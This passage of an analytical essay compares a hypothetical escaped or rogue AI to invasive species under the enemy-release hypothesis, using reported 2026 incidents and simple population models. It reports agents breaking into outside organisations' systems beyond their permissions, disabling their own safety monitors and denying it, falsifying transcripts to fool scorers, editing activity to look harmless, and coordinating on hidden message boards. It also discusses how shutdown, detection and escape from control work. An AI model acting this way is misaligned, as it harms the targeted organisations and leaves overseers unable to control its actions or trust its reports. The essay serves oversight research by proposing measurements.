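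A simple model makes the difference clear. Let b be the rate at which a running copy makes new ones, and m the rate at which people shut copies down. While there are plenty of computers left to use, the number of copies changes at this rate:

dN/dt = (b − m)N

Suppose each copy makes a new one every ten days on average, so b is 0.1 per day. If the developer shuts down unauthorised copies after an average of one hour, m is 24 per day. If outside defenders take 20 days on average, m falls to 0.05, and the population doubles about every two weeks. If they take eight days, m is 0.125 and the population shrinks. The system has escaped more than 99% of the developer's control in both cases, but it can invade only when defenders take 20 days.

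## Running the same checks on a rogue AI

In 2026, several companies disclosed that AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks) had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents are the best evidence so far on the five-step argument that an escaped AI would multiply because it had left its controls behind. The investigations dealt with security, not ecology, so every connection drawn below between their findings and enemy release is an inference.

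### Where the agents were running

The July attack on Hugging Face was not an escape, because the models' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing whether its models could exploit flaws in software, and ran them on isolated virtual computers. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face on July 11 and 12. By July 19, they had also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

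Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' numbers grew because OpenAI launched them in batches on July 8, 10 and 11, not because they reproduced. Over 90% of the 533 active on the message board during the attack quickly took part. Activity then dropped, partly because many of the runs had ended by the morning of July 12. OpenAI's test schedule therefore set the agents' birth rate and much of their death rate.

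The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had its own incident two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and none of them tried to break out of its virtual machines.

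The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists further cases, including an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics in June. The portal held only aggregate data, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. In September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the agents were believed to be OpenAI's.

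On October 20, about 40 agents run by a research company, Trajectory Labs, probed the live website of Epoch AI, an organisation that tests AI on mathematics. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes the incident in Russian, summarising reporting by BleepingComputer. Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

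| Target | Who ran the agents | When | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | July 11–12 | Hugging Face detected it within five days; OpenAI's own alert came after eight |
| Open-source software project | AISI | July 25–28 | AISI's security alert on July 28 |
| Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | June 18 | Australia's prime minister announced it after 98 days |
| Three companies | Irregular, testing Google's Gemini | May | Google confirmed it in September, after a newspaper asked |
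| German wiki | OpenAI, reportedly | By June | A moderator noticed in June; public in September |
| Library and Archives Canada | Unconfirmed | May 28 and June 9 | Outside researchers reported it on September 28 |
| Epoch AI's website | Trajectory Labs | October 20 | Epoch AI noticed the activity |

In every account that identifies the host, the host was a developer or tester who could end the runs. None describes a copy that kept itself running on outside computers. The accounts are evidence of what agents do when restraints are weak and how quickly people notice, but they are not observations of an introduced population. The table would not include a copy that had escaped unnoticed.

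### How strong the restraints were at home

To measure how much outside controls hold a system back, its developer would have to run it with and without them, as ecologists do when they spray half their plants with insecticide.

OpenAI has done something close to this. After the July incident, it measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. *Enemy escape* reports that removing seed-eating insects from nodding thistle in its native range raised the plant's population growth more than 2.5-fold. But OpenAI measured misbehaviour rather than growth, so the 100-fold figure doesn't show that outside controls are what prevent a system from copying itself and gathering resources. The first link in the argument needs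 evidence of that.

The incidents resemble an exclusion experiment without a control group. OpenAI and AISI had both switched off safeguards to see the models' full abilities. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew about the July incident when it refined its monitoring techniques.

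A team at OpenAI had noticed part of the problem much earlier, in late May, when it saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company failed to act on. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt a service that the agents had overloaded. The rebuild happened to erase the agents' message board, but they had a new one by July 8. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or what it meant.

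The argument about escape assumes that control at home is tight. In the earlier example, a developer stopped unauthorised copies after an average of one hour, so the shutdown rate was 24 per day. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in started. If eight days were typical, the shutdown rate at home would be 0.125 per day, and escape would free a system from much less control. Two incidents, both with safeguards off, cannot show what is typical. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

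### Controls lost by leaving, and controls lost at home

An escaped copy might keep more of its old restraints than the argument implies. The developer would still know how the model behaves and could help others recognise it, or ask cloud companies to remove it. The closest ecological equivalent is biological control. AISI worked with GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, to remove what its agents had left there.

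Some agents would not escape their developer. Suppose an agent's program and memory are on a rented server, but it sends every request to a commercial model over the internet. The company that runs the model can stop the agent by closing its account. An agent avoids this only if it has its own copy of the weights or can switch to a public model.

A rogue model would keep the habits it learned in training. In July, such habits restrained some agents. A few called the attack unethical and refused to join, and some took steps to stop the transfer of private data. But over 90% joined during the attack, so trained reluctance was a weak restraint in those conditions.

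An AI system can also lose its controls without moving to a new environment. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that on October 3, an OpenAI agent turned off safety alerts while fixing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the company's chat app and apparently took that as permission to turn off the alerts. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied it. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for either case.

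*Enemy escape* treats this kind of event as a separate route to the same result. When people suppress a predator, its prey escapes without moving. An AI system that disabled its monitors and stayed where it was would keep the developer's hardware and electricity, which a system that left would have to replace. Staying may therefore be better for growth.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, assessed this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Two of its staff also took part in the Hugging Face investigation. METR concludes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the companies' own agents could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating without people's knowledge, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. Counting the controls inside and outside a company, as ecologists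 count enemies in two ranges, would miss this case.

### Outside defenders, from security teams to a wiki moderator

Hugging Face's response is the best evidence that outside defenders can replace some of the lost control. Its team used AI to help detect the break-in, removed the intruders from its systems and cancelled the stolen credentials (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It did this without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on July 17, three days before finding out that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

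In this case, the outside defender noticed before the developer did. That is the reverse of what the argument predicts, although a victim has more reason to look. Hugging Face could evict the agents from its own servers, but only OpenAI could stop them from running. If the weights had been elsewhere, the same agents might have moved on to another target.

Hugging Face's defence also met an obstacle with no obvious parallel in ecology. The team wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models refused because the log was full of attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran a public model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

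Individual people stopped some of the other attempts. In AISI's tests, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who found it suspicious opened it only in a secure environment. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. According to SiliconANGLE, a moderator of the German wiki began deleting the agents' messages in June, and the agents responded by creating backup pages. The activity apparently stopped soon afterwards, but the reports do not establish whether the moderator was the reason.

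Other defences failed or were never tested. Gemini agents got into three companies during Google's tests, and another agent got into the Medicare portal. The developer or tester paid for the computers that the agents' models ran on. An escaped system would have to rent computing power, which usually means passing identity and payment checks, or steal it and keep the owner from noticing. These are probably the most important obstacles to a self-sustaining population, and the 2026 incidents provide almost no evidence about them.

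Like a list of parasites, the list of incidents depends on how hard people have looked. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, about one per 47,000. Axios reported that volunteers searching the web in September kept finding more sites where agents had gathered. More searching will raise the count even if agents behave no worse.

Ecologists estimate what they have missed by comparing independent searches, and the same method would work here. Suppose one team finds 20 such sites and another finds 15, with five in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's sites, so it probably found about a quarter of all sites, which makes the total about 60 (20 × 15 ÷ 5). Together, the teams have found 30 of them. If both teams look in the easiest places, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

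### Growth without the developer's money and hardware

Plants that escape their herbivores by moving may also lose their pollinators. An AI system's developer resembles both, since it can switch the system off but also pays for its chips, electricity and repairs. Escape would therefore lower both the rate at which copies of the AI are shut down and the rate at which new ones are made.

A rough model shows how much the birth rate matters. Suppose each running copy earns e dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run, and that starting a new copy costs S dollars. If copies spend their whole surplus on making more copies, the birth rate is

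b = (e − c) ÷ S

and the population grows only if b is greater than m, the rate at which people shut copies down. With earnings of $150, running costs of $100 and a start-up cost of $1,000, b is 0.05 per day. Defenders who take 20 days on average to remove a copy would just hold the population steady. If earnings drop to $120, b is 0.02, and the same slow defenders are fast enough to shrink it. At $90, the copies cannot pay their own bills and die out even if nobody is looking for them.

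These numbers are invented, and real costs depend on the size of the AI model. A system that stole computing time would pay nothing for it, but the theft would give the owners a reason to hunt the system down, which raises m. The main point of this calculation is that even an uncontrolled system has to earn or steal more than it uses. The incidents provide no estimate of e or S, because agents in a test don't pay for what they use.

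Some information did outlast the agents that wrote it, however. In July, agents passed on unfinished work to others through the message board. In AISI's tests, one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and reused. This is a simple form of inheritance, and the information can remain on outside websites after every agent that contributed to it has stopped. But it has no effect unless new agents read it, just as seeds in dry soil don't sprout until it rains. As long as developers and testers supply all the agents, they can stop supplying new ones.

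### Seven models with the same safeguards off

The last step in the argument is the claim that losing control explains why one system spreads when others do not. Ecologists test the equivalent claim about species by growing invasive and harmless introduced species in the same field. AISI's exercise was a small, accidental version of that experiment, since all seven models had internet access and ran with the developers' hacking filters off.

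| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The safeguards were missing for all the models, so their absence cannot explain the differences between them. Something about Mythos 5, such as its ability or persistence, must also have mattered. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic later found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from its attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. The comparison is weaker than the table suggests because the nine runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused what it had left behind.

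The task mattered too. OpenAI's July test had 898 problems, 198 of which its models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. Every agent in the test had the same weak restraints, but those stuck on apparently impossible tasks were the ones that went looking for help. Trajectory Labs had also given its agents an impossible task and told them never to give up.

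This resembles the finding that houndstongue's spread in Montana owes more to disturbed ground than to the absence of insects that feed on it. Weak control may be necessary for serious misbehaviour and still not explain why some AI systems are dangerous and others are harmless. Control can still matter, since Mythos 5 might have done nothing worth reporting under full safeguards, but the exercise could not test that.

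### Where the comparison with invaders breaks down

Neither weeds nor the insects that eat them plan, and local insects can take decades to start eating a new plant. Human defenders can search for a rogue AI deliberately and warn each other, which is the main reason to expect that any escape by an AI from its enemies would be shorter than a plant's. But defenders can share only what somebody discloses. Hugging Face published its account within days, while the Medicare incident took 98 days to become public and the break-ins by Gemini took about four months.

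AI systems can act on purpose too, and their warnings may travel faster. In July, hundreds of agents began using a new way into Hugging Face within hours of its appearing on the message board. When somebody publicly challenged the AISI agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In October, some of the Trajectory Labs agents went back to Epoch AI's live site after researchers had moved the experiment to a copy. Escaped plants don't deliberately look for ways around barriers. But the July agents did not always cooperate well, and some ignored requests to stop getting in each other's way.

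Copies of one model are more alike than most invading plants or animals, which could help either side. Suppose defenders have a measure that works against 99% of possible systems, and 1,000 copies are running. If the copies are identical, the measure has a 99% chance of removing them all and a 1% chance of removing none. If they all differ, and each has its own 1% chance of surviving, the chance of removing them all is only 0.004%. On average, ten copies survive in both cases. Identical copies are much easier to eliminate completely, but if the measure fails on one, it fails on all of them. If copies can send each other a fix, defenders need to reach all of them before the fix does.

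Identical weights do not guarantee identical behaviour. Only a few models took part in the July incident, yet some agents refused to join while most went along. Copies of the same model probably made different choices depending on what they had read and been asked to do.

The most important difference concerns averages. The pooled ecological studies found no significant average effect of enemy release on growth and survival, but a similar average would be less reassuring for rogue AI because a few cases can dominate the outcome. Suppose 100 AI systems escape as single copies. The expected number of copies falls by 5% a day for 95 of the systems and grows by 5% a day for the other five. The average growth rate is −4.5% a day, but after 90 days the expected total is about 400 copies, nearly all descended from the five.

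Those five lines could still die out early by chance. With a birth rate of 0.1 and a death rate of 0.05 per day, each has a 50% chance of dying out, so there is a 3% chance that all five disappear. Most small introductions of birds and plants die out early in the same way. This gives defenders a reason to act while numbers are low, but they can't rely on chance extinction if there are many escapes.

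A weed also has to become common before it does much damage, whereas an AI system might do serious harm in a single incident, without copying itself. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that the July attack caused no major damage, but that the damage might have been far greater if the agents had chosen a more critical target with weaker security. Those agents were a hosted population that OpenAI could switch off, but for eight days it did not know that it needed to. Enemy release is the wrong model for this kind of harm, because time to detection matters more than whether the system could survive outside.

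### The missing measurements

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. To turn this count into a rate, companies would also have to publish how many runs they examined and how often their monitors miss a planted example.

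Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* looks for AI hacking agents outside the companies by running decoy servers that look vulnerable. The project has logged more than 16 million interactions, but one program can produce thousands of them, so the total doesn't show how many agents were involved. The decoys also detect only agents that attack strangers' servers, so they would miss a copy that quietly rented a computer instead.

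Verma (2026) argued in December, in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do. Agents' logs may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but human investigators read the same transcripts.

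The table lists what each link would need. The AI counterparts and proposed measurements are inferences from the ecology, with two exceptions. METR proposes systematic incident tracking, and Rana and Singh propose shutdown tests whose terms developers set in advance.

| Link | Ecological finding | AI counterpart (inferred) | Evidence so far | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control at home | Enemies limit many species, but have weak effects on land plants on average | Monitoring, limits on access and the power to stop a run | ChatGPT's instructions and software cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by up to 100-fold or more; OpenAI's alert took eight days | Self-copying and resource gathering with and without each control, on a sealed network; shutdown tests |
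| Enemy loss | Usually real, though often smaller after correction | Controls that no longer reach a copy outside | No documented escape; two agents disabled monitoring while still inside OpenAI | The time needed to stop the same test program inside and outside the developer's systems |
| No replacement | New enemies make up for part of the loss, and native herbivores suppress many newcomers | Cloud companies, security teams, payment checks and alert individuals | Some targets noticed within days, while other cases took months to surface; payment checks hardly tested | Detection rates in staged exercises, including the failures; systematic incident tracking; overlap between independent searches |
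| Better performance | No significant average effect on fitness, with very wide variation | Copies start faster than people remove them | None, because developers and testers launched all the agents they are known to have hosted | Working copies made per copy before removal; income minus running costs |
| Invasiveness | Garden experiments found no more release in invasive plants than in harmless introduced ones | Lost control, and not ability or task, separates dangerous systems from harmless ones | One of seven models took 17 of 19 unsanctioned actions, with safeguards off for all seven | Several models given the same tasks, each with and without safeguards |
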